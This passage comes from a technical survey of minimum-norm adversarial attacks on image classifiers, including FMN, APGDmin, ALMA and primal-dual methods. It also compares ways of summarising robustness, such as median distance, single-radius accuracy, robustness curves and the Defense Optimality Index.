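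On the same network under L1, FMN needed 48 forward passes to come within 10% of its own final distance, compared with 124 for FAB and 674 for Brendel–Bethge. Under L2, DDN needed 13 and FMN 28.

Pintor and colleagues also compared FMN with projected gradient descent on two undefended ImageNet networks, choosing the step sizes for both attacks on 20 validation images. At an L2 radius of 0.15 on a ResNet-18, FMN succeeded on 65.8% of images, compared with 61.7% for projected gradient descent. Under L1 the gap was 7 to 9 points, and under L∞ it was 4 points on one network and zero on the other.

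### Oscillation and the step schedule

Both attacks cross the boundary repeatedly, and the final perturbation can be too long if the radius never lands just outside the boundary at the right moment. DDN's constant γ keeps the swings in radius equally large to the end. FMN's decaying γ shrinks them, but the result then depends on how well the schedule fits the number of steps.

Suppose FMN runs for ten iterations on the ellipse as before, but with γ starting at 0.05 instead of 0.2. Every iteration after the first succeeds and shrinks the radius, but the shrinking slows too early, and the attack stops at 0.374, 7% above the minimum of 0.350. In general, K iterations of the cosine schedule can shrink the radius to no less than about e^(−Kγ₀/2) of its first value. For γ₀ = 0.05, that is 78% with ten iterations and 8% with a hundred, so the limit matters only in short runs.

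DDN has a similar problem with its starting radius. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the median distance was about 0.13. Shrinking the radius from 1 to 0.13 in steps of 5% takes 40 iterations of a 100-iteration run. Short runs also leave fewer iterations for finding the right direction. For the hardest of 100 target classes on ImageNet, DDN's mean distance was 1.71 after 100 iterations and 1.22 after 1,000. On undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the extra iterations improved untargeted attacks by only about 2%.

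FMN's settings can matter even in long runs. On the provably trained MNIST network, with 1,000 steps per run, the median L1 distance was 1.96 with the best setting for each image and 4.99 with one setting for all images.

### Tuning FMN automatically

*Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (Piras, Floris and colleagues, 2023) made the loss, optimizer and step schedule of FMN interchangeable. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) built on this work and automated the choice of settings for L∞ attacks.

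The new version chooses its loss from the logit margin, cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein designed for AutoAttack. DLR divides the logit margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For the photograph with logits 5, 3 and 1, the size of the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5, and it stays 0.5 if all the logits become 100 times larger. The formula in *HO-FMN* has the second-largest logit in the denominator in place of the third-largest, which must be a misprint, because the size of the ratio would then be 1 for every correctly classified image.

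Plain gradient descent can use either a cosine schedule or one that cuts an image's step size when its loss stops improving. Adam and AdaMax adjust their own steps. Combining these four setups with three losses gives twelve configurations. For simplicity, the attack also drops FMN's distance estimate and starts with an infinite radius, since the estimate would need a second gradient whenever the loss isn't the logit margin.

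Bayesian optimization tunes the step size, momentum and other settings for each configuration on each network. It first tries eight combinations spread over the allowed ranges, then fits a statistical model that predicts the median distance for untried combinations, and uses the predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next trial. Each trial attacks 128 images for 200 steps. After 32 trials, it keeps the combination with the smallest median distance.

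Mura and colleagues tested the tuned attack on nine CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet networks, all trained to resist L∞ attacks. The best configuration from tuning lowered every network's accuracy under attack by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points compared with FMN's default settings. Accuracies ranged from 61% to 74% under the default attack and from 59% to 72% under the tuned one, so the default settings accounted for only a small part of the measured robustness.

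The best configuration used the DLR loss for all nine CIFAR-10 networks, but for only one of the three ImageNet networks. Mura and colleagues attribute DLR's success to its insensitivity to the scale of the logits, which makes the step size easier to tune. That can't be the whole explanation, because under L∞ their attack keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, and multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't change those signs. The choice of optimizer mattered little on CIFAR-10, where the three best configurations for each network had median distances within 3% of each other.

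They also compared the tuned attack with APGD, the projected gradient attack in AutoAttack, run without restarts. They report that their attack was stronger on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 networks and on all three ImageNet networks. The CIFAR-10 count uses the best of three tuned configurations for each network. The top-ranked configuration was stronger than the better of APGD's two versions on four CIFAR-10 networks, equal on one and weaker on four, by at most 0.6 points. On ImageNet, it was stronger on all three networks, by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

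APGD needs a separate run for each radius, so Mura and colleagues also ran it inside a binary search to find minimum distances. On one CIFAR-10 network, this search took about 15 seconds to reach a median distance of 0.054 on 128 images, while the tuned FMN reached 0.053 in about 5. These times exclude tuning, which took 263 seconds per configuration, or about 53 minutes for all twelve. At these speeds, tuning every configuration would save time overall only in an evaluation with tens of thousands of images.

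### APGDmin: a fixed-budget attack with a moving radius

APGD itself needs little tuning because it adjusts its step size according to its progress. At checkpoints during the run, it halves the step size if the search has stalled and resumes from the best point so far. Scionis and colleagues turned it into a minimum-norm attack for L1, L2 and L∞, called APGDmin, by giving it a radius like FMN's:

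1. The first radius comes from the same linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, with the dual norm of the gradient.
2. After a success, the radius shrinks toward the length of the best perturbation so far. After a failure it grows. The rate of change follows a cosine schedule.
3. Whenever the radius changes, the step size changes by the same ratio. If the radius falls from 0.6 to 0.48, the step becomes 20% shorter too, and so stays in proportion to the ball.
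4. At a checkpoint, the attack halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example.

Under L1, as in the L1 version of APGD, its steps change only some coordinates, its checkpoints account for the perturbation's sparsity, and it projects onto the points that lie in both the L1 ball and the valid pixel range. FMN instead projects onto the ball and then clips, which can leave the perturbation shorter than the radius allows.

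APGDmin can adjust its step size when a search stalls, whereas FMN's step size follows a schedule fixed before the run. The rate at which APGDmin's radius changes still follows a cosine, so a short run can end before the radius has shrunk enough, as FMN's did on the ellipse. One indication of APGDmin's strength is its share of the computation when Scionis and colleagues combined attacks to find the shortest perturbations across 17 networks. Of 4,000 forward and backward passes per image, their selection procedure gave APGDmin 2,900 under L1, 1,600 under L2 and 3,200 under L∞, where FMN received the remaining 800.

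## Augmented Lagrangian and primal-dual attacks

The Carlini–Wagner attack uses most of its computation to find the penalty weight c, because each trial value needs its own minimization. DDN and FMN don't use c, but their projection steps must be designed for the norm. Lagrangian attacks keep a weighted penalty like Carlini and Wagner's but adjust the weight while optimizing the perturbation, so a single run is enough. They can also minimize distances other than Lp norms.

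### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

Under L2, the minimum-norm problem asks for the smallest ‖δ‖² subject to f(x + δ) ≥ 0, where f is the logit margin. Its Lagrangian combines the two parts into one function,

L(δ, λ) = ‖δ‖² − λ · f(x + δ), with λ ≥ 0,

and the number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The function describes a game in which one player chooses δ to make L small and the other chooses λ to make it large. As long as the label is unchanged, f is negative and the second player can raise L without limit by increasing λ. Once the label has changed, the second player's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves only ‖δ‖². The first player therefore does best with the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary, which is the solution of the original problem.

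The multiplier weighs misclassification against distance, as c does. But whereas Carlini and Wagner fix c for a whole minimization and change it between runs by binary search, a Lagrangian attack changes λ during the run. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −f, so gradient ascent gives the update

λ ← max(λ − η · f(x + δ), 0),

where η is the dual step. The multiplier rises while the margin is negative and falls when it is positive.

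In the running example, the δ that minimizes L for a given λ leads to the point x₁ = 1/(1 − λ), x₂ = 0.5/(1 − 4λ), as it did for c. With η = 0.02 and a first multiplier of 0.050, the updates proceed as follows:

| λ | Point | f | Length of δ | Lower bound on the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | (1.053, 0.625) | −1.33 | 0.136 | 0.291 |
| 0.077 | (1.083, 0.721) | −0.75 | 0.236 | 0.336 |
| 0.092 | (1.101, 0.789) | −0.30 | 0.306 | 0.348 |
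| 0.098 | (1.108, 0.820) | −0.08 | 0.338 | 0.349 |

The multiplier λ approaches 0.0997, the smallest c that worked in the Carlini–Wagner objective, and the perturbed input approaches the nearest boundary point, at distance 0.350. Near the end, each update removes almost 80% of the remaining error in λ.

Every point in the table still has the original label, so an attack that stopped there would have no adversarial example to return. With a dual step of 0.04, the multiplier overshoots. The second multiplier is then 0.103, and the point lies outside the ellipse at distance 0.370. With steps above about 0.05, the updates no longer converge. Practical attacks let the multiplier overshoot and keep the shortest perturbation that changed the label during the run.

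### What convexity guarantees

The last column of the table comes from the dual problem. For a fixed λ, let q(λ) be the smallest value of L over all perturbations. Any perturbation that changes the label has f ≥ 0, so ‖δ‖² ≥ ‖δ‖² − λf ≥ q(λ). The square root of q(λ) is therefore a lower bound on the minimal distance for every λ, and the multiplier updates are meant to find the best such bound. If the distance is convex and the allowed points form a convex set, the best bound equals the true distance under mild conditions. The two are also equal for the ellipse, even though its misclassified points don't form a convex set, because L is a convex function of δ for every λ below 0.25.

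For a neural network, the lower bound is no longer guaranteed. It holds only if q(λ) is the smallest value of L over all perturbations, but gradient descent finds only a local minimum. The value of L there may be too high, so the computed value can exceed the true distance. The best bound may also be smaller than the true distance, in which case no value of λ leads to the nearest boundary point.

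Gradient descent on the Lagrangian can fail even when the input is one-dimensional. Suppose the attack starts at x = 0 and the margin is x³ − 1, so that the label changes at x = 1. The Lagrangian is x² − λ(x³ − 1). Its slope at x = 1 is zero when λ = 2/3, but its second derivative there is 2 − 6λ = −2, so the boundary point is a local maximum. Gradient descent moves away from it, either back toward 0 or further out. The Carlini–Wagner hinge avoids this problem because its slope drops to zero at the boundary, and an augmented Lagrangian avoids it by adding curvature.

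### ALMA: merging the two loops

An augmented Lagrangian method replaces the term −λf with a curved penalty function. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) introduced ALMA (Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks), an attack based on this method. Rony had also led the work on DDN.

ALMA measures the constraint with h, the scale-independent DLR loss with its sign reversed. It is positive while the label is correct and negative once it has changed, and for the photograph with logits 5, 3 and 1 it is 0.5. The attack minimizes D(x + δ, x) + P(h), where D is the distance and

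P(h) = λh + λρh² + ρ²h³/6 for h ≥ 0, and λh/(1 − ρh) for h < 0.

The penalty parameter ρ sets how sharply P bends. The slope of P is λ at h = 0, larger for positive h and smaller for negative h. In the one-dimensional example, with h = 1 − x³, the penalty raises the second derivative at the boundary point from −2 to −2 + 12ρ, so the point becomes a minimum for any ρ above 1/6.

In the textbook method, an inner loop minimizes the function almost completely for fixed λ and ρ. An outer loop then sets λ to the slope of P at the current h, and multiplies ρ by a factor between 2 and 100 if the constraint violation has not decreased enough. At the boundary, the slope equals λ, so the multiplier stops changing. In general optimization, the main advantage over a plain penalty is that λ approaches the true multiplier, so the penalty weight doesn't have to grow until the problem becomes numerically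 difficult.

Rony and colleagues found this too slow for adversarial attacks, which usually run for a few hundred iterations in total. It also needs a rule for when to stop the inner loop, which is hard to design. ALMA therefore updates the perturbation and the multiplier together in every iteration:

1. Compute h at the current image, with one forward pass.
2. Compute the slope of P at h and move λ part of the way toward it: new λ = α · (old λ) + (1 − α) · slope.
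3. Take one gradient step on D + P, and clip the pixels to their valid range.
4. Every ten iterations, multiply ρ by 1.2 if no adversarial example has appeared yet and h has fallen by less than 5% since the last check.

Both λ and ρ start at 1. For the photograph, the slope at h = 0.5 is 1 + 1 + 0.125 = 2.125. λ then rises to 1.56 with α = 0.5, the setting for 100 iterations, and to 1.11 with α = 0.9, the setting for 1,000. The averaging in the second step prevents sudden jumps in λ, which would make the penalty dominate and lengthen the perturbation. On one MNIST digit, the final L2 distance was 2.13 without averaging and 1.71 with it.

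Distances differ widely in scale, so ALMA sets the step size separately for each image. It searches for the step size at which the first step increases D by a preset amount, such as 0.5 for L1 or 0.1 for L2. On the ellipse, the first L2 step would lead from (1, 0.5) to (1.045, 0.589). The step size stays constant until the attack finds a misclassified image, then shrinks exponentially to a hundredth of its initial value. ALMA uses RMSProp with momentum as its optimizer. Like Adam, RMSProp rescales each coordinate by the size of its past gradients.

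### ALMA's results

Rony and colleagues tested ALMA with 100 and 1,000 iterations, each using one forward and one backward pass, on four MNIST, three CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet networks. The next table gives the geometric mean of the networks' median distances, with success rates below 98% in brackets. It shows ALMA at both budgets and every other attack at its larger budget.

| Attack | MNIST, L1 | CIFAR-10, L1 | ImageNet, L1 | MNIST, L2 | CIFAR-10, L2 | ImageNet, L2 |
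|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA, 100 iterations | 11.45 | 4.31 | 19.79 | 2.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| ALMA, 1,000 iterations | 7.16 | 3.69 | 12.10 | 1.61 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| FMN | 7.34 (95.4%) | 3.54 | 7.58 (93.9%) | 1.77 (96.0%) | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| FAB | 24.21 | 3.78 | 8.88 (89.1%) | 1.77 (96.3%) | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| DDN | – | – | – | 1.61 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| EAD | 19.19 (97.8%) | 5.44 | 12.83 | – | – | – |
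| Carlini–Wagner | – | – | – | none (40.2%) | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Targeted APGD with binary search | – | – | – | 2.52 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

ALMA with 1,000 iterations was the only attack to succeed on every image in all six columns, and its L2 distances were at or close to the best. The targeted version of APGD matched or slightly beat ALMA's distances on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but needed more than 10,000 passes per image against ALMA's 2,000. The MNIST result is an average over four networks on which the attacks performed very differently. ALMA beat DDN on three of them. On the fourth, which was trained for provable robustness, DDN had the smaller median distance, 0.97 against 1.26, but failed on 0.7% of the images.

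ALMA did worse under L1, where its median distance on ImageNet was 60% longer than FMN's. FMN and FAB failed on some images, as Rony and colleagues point out, but this explains little of the gap because the median comes from the robustness curve, which already counts a failure as an infinite distance. The cause may be ALMA's ordinary gradient steps, which Chen and colleagues had found to handle the kink of the L1 norm badly when they developed EAD.

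ALMA's advantage is clearer for distances without a simple projection, since it needs only a distance that it can differentiate. Rony and colleagues tested three that aim to match human perception:

- CIEDE2000 is a formula for the difference between two colours. A value below 1 is generally invisible.
- LPIPS compares the internal features that a neural network computes for two images.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, scores how alike two images are, so the attack minimizes 1 − SSIM.

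Under CIEDE2000, ALMA's distance was 0.78 on CIFAR-10 and 0.63 on ImageNet. A Carlini–Wagner attack adapted to this measure found 0.93 and 1.39, using more than 11,000 passes per image. An existing CIEDE2000 attack did much worse, but Rony and colleagues found errors in its code that made its distances and gradients wrong. Under LPIPS, the adapted Carlini–Wagner attack found smaller distances than ALMA on CIFAR-10 (0.0047 against 0.0060) but larger ones on ImageNet (0.0207 against 0.0113). Rony and colleagues knew of no earlier gradient attack on SSIM to compare against.

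### PDGD: descent on the perturbation, ascent on the multiplier

*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) stays closer to the two-player game. Its first attack is called primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD) because the perturbation is the primal variable and the multiplier is the dual variable. PDGD gives the two players different objectives because the true constraint, that the label must change, has no useful gradient.

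The first player minimizes

λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂ · log(1 + e^(−f(x + δ))),

where the two weights are positive and add up to 1. The logarithm is a smooth stand-in for the constraint, and it falls as the margin rises. The second player looks only at the label. The attack raises λ₂ when the label is unchanged and lowers it when the label has changed. The printed formula for this player would never lower the weight after a success, but the text describes a reduction.

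Each iteration takes one Adam step on δ, clips the pixels, updates the weights and records the current perturbation if it is the shortest so far to change the label. The weight update is multiplicative, which keeps the weights positive and lets them change quickly. With the published learning rate of 0.1, each failure raises the ratio λ₂/λ₁, which plays the role of c, by about 10% before any smoothing, so fewer than a hundred consecutive failures would raise it a thousandfold. Within its 500 iterations, the attack can therefore cover much of the range over which the best c varies between images.

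Using two objectives weakens the theory. When both players share one function, one player's loss is the other's gain, and in the convex case the game settles at a point that solves the original problem. With different functions, Matyasko and Chau can rely only on a weaker result, a correlated equilibrium. This means that neither player could have done better over the whole run by following certain simple alternative strategies, but it does not guarantee that any single perturbation is the shortest.

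### Proximal operators

PDGD still needs the gradient of the norm. L0 has no useful gradient, and the kinks of L1 and L∞ slow gradient descent down. Primal-dual proximal gradient descent, or PDPGD, takes the gradient step on the logarithmic loss alone and then handles the norm exactly with a proximal operator. For a norm and a weight s, this operator maps a vector v to the u that minimizes

s‖u‖ + ½‖u − v‖₂².

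The operator reduces the norm without moving far from v, and it has a simple formula for each of the four norms. The last column shows the result for v = (0.3, −0.4, 0) with s = 0.05.

| Norm | Proximal operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | sign(vᵢ) · max(\|vᵢ\| − s, 0): shrink every change by s, stopping at zero | (0.25, −0.35, 0) |
| L2 | max(1 − s/‖v‖₂, 0) · v: shorten the whole vector by s | (0.27, −0.36, 0) |
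| L∞ | v minus its projection onto the L1 ball of radius s: lower the largest changes to a common ceiling | (0.3, −0.35, 0) |
| L0 | keep vᵢ if \|vᵢ\| > √(2s), otherwise set it to zero | (0, −0.4, 0) |

The first three operators all subtract from v its projection onto the ball of radius s in the dual norm. The L1 operator is EAD's shrinkage step. The L∞ operator lowers all the largest changes together instead of one at a time, which solves the problem that made Carlini and Wagner give up on penalizing ‖δ‖∞ directly. Matyasko and Chau also derived an L0 operator for colour images that keeps or removes all three colour values of a pixel together.

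PDPGD sets s to the step size times the current weight of the norm relative to the loss, so a larger s corresponds to a smaller c. On the ellipse, the shortest L1 perturbation is (0, 0.366). The gradient of the margin there is (2, 6.93), and since f = 0, the loss falls at half that rate. With a step size of 0.1, the gradient step leads to (0.1, 0.712). If the norm's relative weight is 3.46, then s is 0.346, and the operator sets the first coordinate to zero and reduces the second to 0.366. This returns the perturbation to its starting value, so the shortest L1 perturbation is a fixed point of the attack at this weight.

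For convex functions with a kink, the error of ordinary gradient methods shrinks as 1/√T after T steps, while that of proximal methods shrinks as 1/T. Reducing the error tenfold then takes ten times as many steps instead of a hundred times as many. These rates assume a convex loss and a fixed weight, but a network's loss is not convex and PDPGD changes the weight in every iteration. Under L0, the problem would be non-convex even for a linear classifier, because the number of changed coordinates is not a convex function.

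### How the primal-dual attacks compare

Matyasko and Chau used the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from the FAB experiments and three networks for Restricted ImageNet. They ran 500 iterations per start, refined the best result with 500 more, and chose each network's learning rate from three options. The next table gives mean distances on the networks trained against L∞ attacks. The L0 distances count pixels. CornerSearch is an L0 attack that uses only the classifier's outputs.

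| Dataset and norm | Best earlier attack | Primal-dual, 10 starts | Primal-dual, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.320 (Brendel–Bethge) | 0.318 | 0.316 |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.12 (FAB) | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| MNIST, L1 | 3.48 (FAB) | 2.59 | 2.32 |
| MNIST, L0 | 3.85 (CornerSearch) | 4.27 | 3.82 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.0237 (FAB) | 0.0234 | 0.0232 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.715 (FAB) | 0.699 | 0.695 |
| CIFAR-10, L1 | 5.63 (EAD) | 5.38 | 5.09 |
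| CIFAR-10, L0 | 5.76 (CornerSearch) | 4.38 | 3.99 |

The new attacks found the shortest average perturbation in 35 of the 36 combinations of dataset, network and norm. In the remaining case, the L∞-trained Restricted ImageNet network under L1, EAD found a distance of 40.4 against 47.9. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new attacks improved on the best earlier attack by only 1% to 5% under L∞ and L2, but by up to about a third under L1 and L0.

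Part of this advantage came from using more computation. A hundred starts of 500 iterations take about 100,000 passes per image, while DDN used a single run of 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10. With 10 starts, the L2 attack took 1,157 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. DDN took 165 seconds, and its perturbations were 3% to 8% longer. FAB with 100 starts took 20,590 seconds and was less accurate than the primal-dual attack with 10.

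Cinà and colleagues ran every attack in their benchmark with its default settings and a limit of 2,000 passes. The next table gives the scores out of 100.

| Norm | Primal-dual, CIFAR-10 | Best attack, CIFAR-10 | Primal-dual, ImageNet | Best attack, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 93.2 | 93.2 (PDPGD) | 97.3 | 98.0 (APGD) |
| L∞ | 90.8 | 97.6 (targeted APGD) | 98.2 | 99.2 (targeted APGD) |
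| L0 | 39.3 | 98.4 (σ-zero) | 53.6 | 99.8 (σ-zero) |

PDPGD remained strong under L1, and on ImageNet it ran in about a third of APGD's time. Under L2, PDGD scored 91.7 on CIFAR-10, close to DDN's 92.9. Under L0, PDPGD fell far behind both σ-zero, which didn't exist in 2021, and FMN, which scored 85.3 on CIFAR-10 and 87.5 on ImageNet. The default settings and the lack of repeated starts may account for some of the drop.

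ALMA ranked fourth under L1 on ImageNet, with a score of 92.5. It was not among the five best attacks under L2 on either dataset, although two of its developers helped build the benchmark. On one CIFAR-10 network, trained to be less confident on adversarial inputs, it scored 62.5 under L2 while DDN scored 97.9. These uneven results are a reason to run several minimum-norm attacks and keep the smallest perturbation for each image, as the ensembles of Scionis and colleagues do.

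## Minimal adversarial distance as a measure of robustness

To compare two classifiers, researchers have to condense the thousand or more distances that a minimum-norm attack finds into a few numbers, and the choice of summary can change which classifier appears more robust.

### Mean, median and area under the curve

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a classifier's robustness as its mean relative distance, the average of ‖δ‖₂/‖x‖₂ over the test images. Carlini and colleagues give another common definition, the mean or median of the unnormalized minimal distance. The median is the radius at which the robustness curve falls to 50%. The area under the curve covers every radius, and it equals the mean distance if misclassified inputs count as distance zero. This is because each of the N inputs adds 1/N to the height of the curve until the radius reaches that input's distance d, which adds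 d/N to the area.

Suppose classifier A has the five distances used in the first robustness-curve example (0, 0.1, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.9) and classifier B has distances 0.2, 0.25, 0.37, 0.38 and 0.4.

| Summary | A | B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance (area under the whole curve) | 0.35 | 0.32 | A |
| Median distance | 0.35 | 0.37 | B |
| Accuracy at radius 0.15 | 60% | 100% | B |
| Accuracy at radius 0.5 | 20% | 0% | A |
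| Area under the curve up to radius 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.32 | B |

A has the higher mean only because of one outlier, the input at 0.9. If that distance were 0.6, A's mean would drop to 0.29, but its median and its accuracy at 0.5 would stay the same.

Papers also differ in how they treat misclassified inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure the distance to any change in the predicted label, so an image that the network already gets wrong still has a positive distance. GoogLeNet mislabelled 31.3% of their ImageNet images, and those images still count towards its robustness. By this definition, a classifier that gives every input the same label is infinitely robust. Other papers leave misclassified inputs out. Excluding them would raise A's median from 0.35 to 0.375, so A would rank above B because of its own mistake.

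Failed attacks can also distort the mean. If the attack on A fails on the input with distance 0.9 and the evaluator averages only the successes, A's mean falls to 0.21, and A looks less robust because the attack was weaker. The median stays at 0.35 if the evaluator counts the failure as an infinite distance.

The median and the area both depend on clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed inputs that a classifier gets right. A classifier with 45% clean accuracy has a median of zero, however far its correct inputs are from the boundary. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that the area does not fairly compare models with different clean accuracy. In *RoBIC*, Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) instead use the half-distortion, the distance at which accuracy falls to half its initial value. They found that the accuracy of ImageNet networks falls almost exactly exponentially with distance,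 so clean accuracy and half-distortion together determine the whole curve.

Two of their networks, the early AlexNet and the newer CSPResNeXt50, compare differently depending on the summary statistic. AlexNet looks more robust by half-distortion, at 0.19 against 0.13, measured as the root mean square change in grey levels. But its clean accuracy is only 56.8%, compared with 84.6% for CSPResNeXt50. If both accuracy curves are exponential, the mean distances are almost equal, at about 0.16, and CSPResNeXt50 has the larger median, 0.099 against 0.035.

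### Why distances on different datasets are not comparable

The same change to an image can have different lengths in different programs. Maho and colleagues point out that most networks take pixel values from 0 to 1, but others use −1 to 1 or −3 to 3. On a scale from −1 to 1, every distance is twice as long as on a scale from 0 to 1.

L2 distances also depend on image size. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2.3 grey levels, but each value of a 224 × 224 colour image by only 0.3. Dividing by the square root of the number of values, as Maho and colleagues do, removes this effect. Dividing by ‖x‖₂, as in the mean relative distance, also removes it, but makes the result depend on brightness. For example, inverting the colours of an MNIST digit, and having the classifier invert them back, leaves L2 distances unchanged but lowers the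 relative distance, because the white background increases ‖x‖₂.

Datasets also differ in how far apart their classes are. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the smallest L∞ distance between two images of different classes. It was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. No classifier can give both labels to the midpoint between two such images, which is half that distance from each. Perfect accuracy is therefore possible at an L∞ radius of 0.3 on their MNIST images, but impossible on the traffic signs at radii of about 0.035 or more. Risse and colleagues place this limit at the full distance between the images, twice what the midpoint argument allows.

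### The case for a single radius

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of defended networks, and *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness. It ranks networks by accuracy under AutoAttack at one radius. The radius is 8/255 under L∞ or 0.5 under L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 under L∞ for ImageNet.

A fixed radius gives every defense the same threat model, or assumptions about what an attacker can do. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) takes its radii from earlier papers, which chose them so that perturbations within the radius should not change the true label, and ranks networks under the threat model used in training. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a stated threat model, a defense's claims are often either impossible or trivial to refute. Accuracy at the stated radius tests the claim that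 the defense's developers made.

Measuring robustness at a single radius also avoids most of the problems with averages. A misclassified input counts as an error at every radius, an outlier counts as one surviving input, and no distance has to be made up when an attack fails. The resulting percentage can be compared across networks on the same dataset.

Fixed-budget attacks also need less computation, because they can stop on each image as soon as they find a misclassification within the radius. AutoAttack runs each of its four attacks only on the images that the previous ones failed to break. A minimum-norm attack has to continue after its first success to look for a smaller perturbation.

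### The case for the whole curve

In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert (2019) proposed curves to separate the analysis of robustness from the choice of a threshold. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also reports curves, using a binary search over ε to turn fixed-budget attacks into minimum-norm ones. Most papers, however, reported results at only a few radii. Risse and colleagues counted 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 gave results for only one radius.

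Their own comparison shows that accuracy at a single radius can be misleading. They tested small CIFAR-10 networks with two convolutional layers each, trained by four methods meant to improve robustness. The next table gives the networks' accuracy under L∞ attack.

| Training method | Radius 1/255 | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Provably robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
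| Margin regularization with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularization for L1 and L∞ | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at the smallest radius and last at the largest, where it is only one point behind third place. All three radii are within the range that CIFAR-10 papers typically use.

Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two disjoint finite sets of radii, there are two classifiers such that one is more robust at every radius in the first set and the other at every radius in the second. Their construction places inputs on a line, with one class on the left, the other on the right, and a wide gap between them. Both classifiers are perfectly accurate, but one has its boundary near the left group and the other near the right group. As the radius grows, the first classifier is robust on fewer of the left inputs, and the second on fewer of the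 right inputs. The inputs can be placed so that the more robust classifier changes as often as desired.

A curve can also show whether a defense is tuned to one radius. Two of the networks in the study, trained on MNIST and on a set of clothing images at an L∞ radius of 0.1, had curves that bent at about 0.1. Risse and colleagues suggest this may be a sign of overfitting to that radius. A training method that moves the boundary just beyond the benchmark's radius scores well but gives little benefit at larger distances.

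Carlini and colleagues advise extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every input, to check that the attack works. Even then, if an attack works better on one network than on another, the measured curves may cross where the true curves do not.

### Thirty defenses at every radius

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues reported how often rankings change among defenses that researchers use. They used ensembles of minimum-norm attacks to compute curves for 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet networks on 1,000 images each. Their AutoAttack runs at ten radii show how the rankings change.

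Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five ranks as the radius varied. Under L∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two ranks. Some of these moves come from very small differences. For example, at the standard L∞ radius, two of the best CIFAR-10 networks were 0.1 percentage points apart, which is one image out of 1,000.

At an L2 radius of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ attacks kept 70.3% accuracy, while one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together kept 58.9%. At larger radii, the second network was more accurate. Under L∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks, on ImageNet, whose accuracy ranking reversed beyond the standard radius.

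To rank defenses without choosing a radius, they propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). It compares each network with a defense frontier, an imaginary network that has, for every image, the largest distance found for any network in the pool:

DOI = area under the network's curve / area under the frontier's curve.

If A and B make up the whole pool and their distances are for the same five images in the same order, the frontier distances are 0.2, 0.25, 0.37, 0.4 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.424. The DOI is 0.35/0.424 = 0.83 for A and 0.32/0.424 = 0.75 for B.

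Each area covers every distance found, so it is a mean distance, and ranking by DOI is the same as ranking by the mean. Like the mean, the index is sensitive to outliers and clean accuracy. It also gives equal weight to every radius up to the largest distance found for any image, including radii at which people would easily notice the change. Scionis and colleagues advise considering which part of the curve matters for the application when choosing between two defenses.

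The scores also depend on which networks are in the pool. If a third classifier had a distance of 2 for the first image, the frontier's mean would rise to 0.784, and A's DOI would fall from 0.83 to 0.45 even though A had not changed. A and B would keep the same order because their scores have the same denominator. Scionis and colleagues fix and publish their pool so that later scores have a common reference. Their attacks all use gradients, so a defense that masks its gradients could still get too high a score.

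In the published CIFAR-10 results, the ranking of networks changes much more under L2 than under L∞ when it is based on DOI, which covers the whole curve, instead of accuracy at a single radius. Under L∞, no network moves more than two places from its rank at the standard radius, except for three that all have zero accuracy there. Under L2, a network trained against L1 attacks is 14th at radius 0.5 but third by DOI.

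The choice of norm matters even more. The next table gives the DOI ranks, out of 20, of five CIFAR-10 networks.

| Trained against | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 attacks | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| L1 attacks | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| L2 attacks | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| L∞ attacks | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ attacks | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

On ImageNet, where all ten networks were trained against L∞ attacks, the rankings agree much better. The same five networks make up the top half under L0, L1 and L2, and four of them are also in the top half under L∞.

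### Is Lp distance the right thing to measure?

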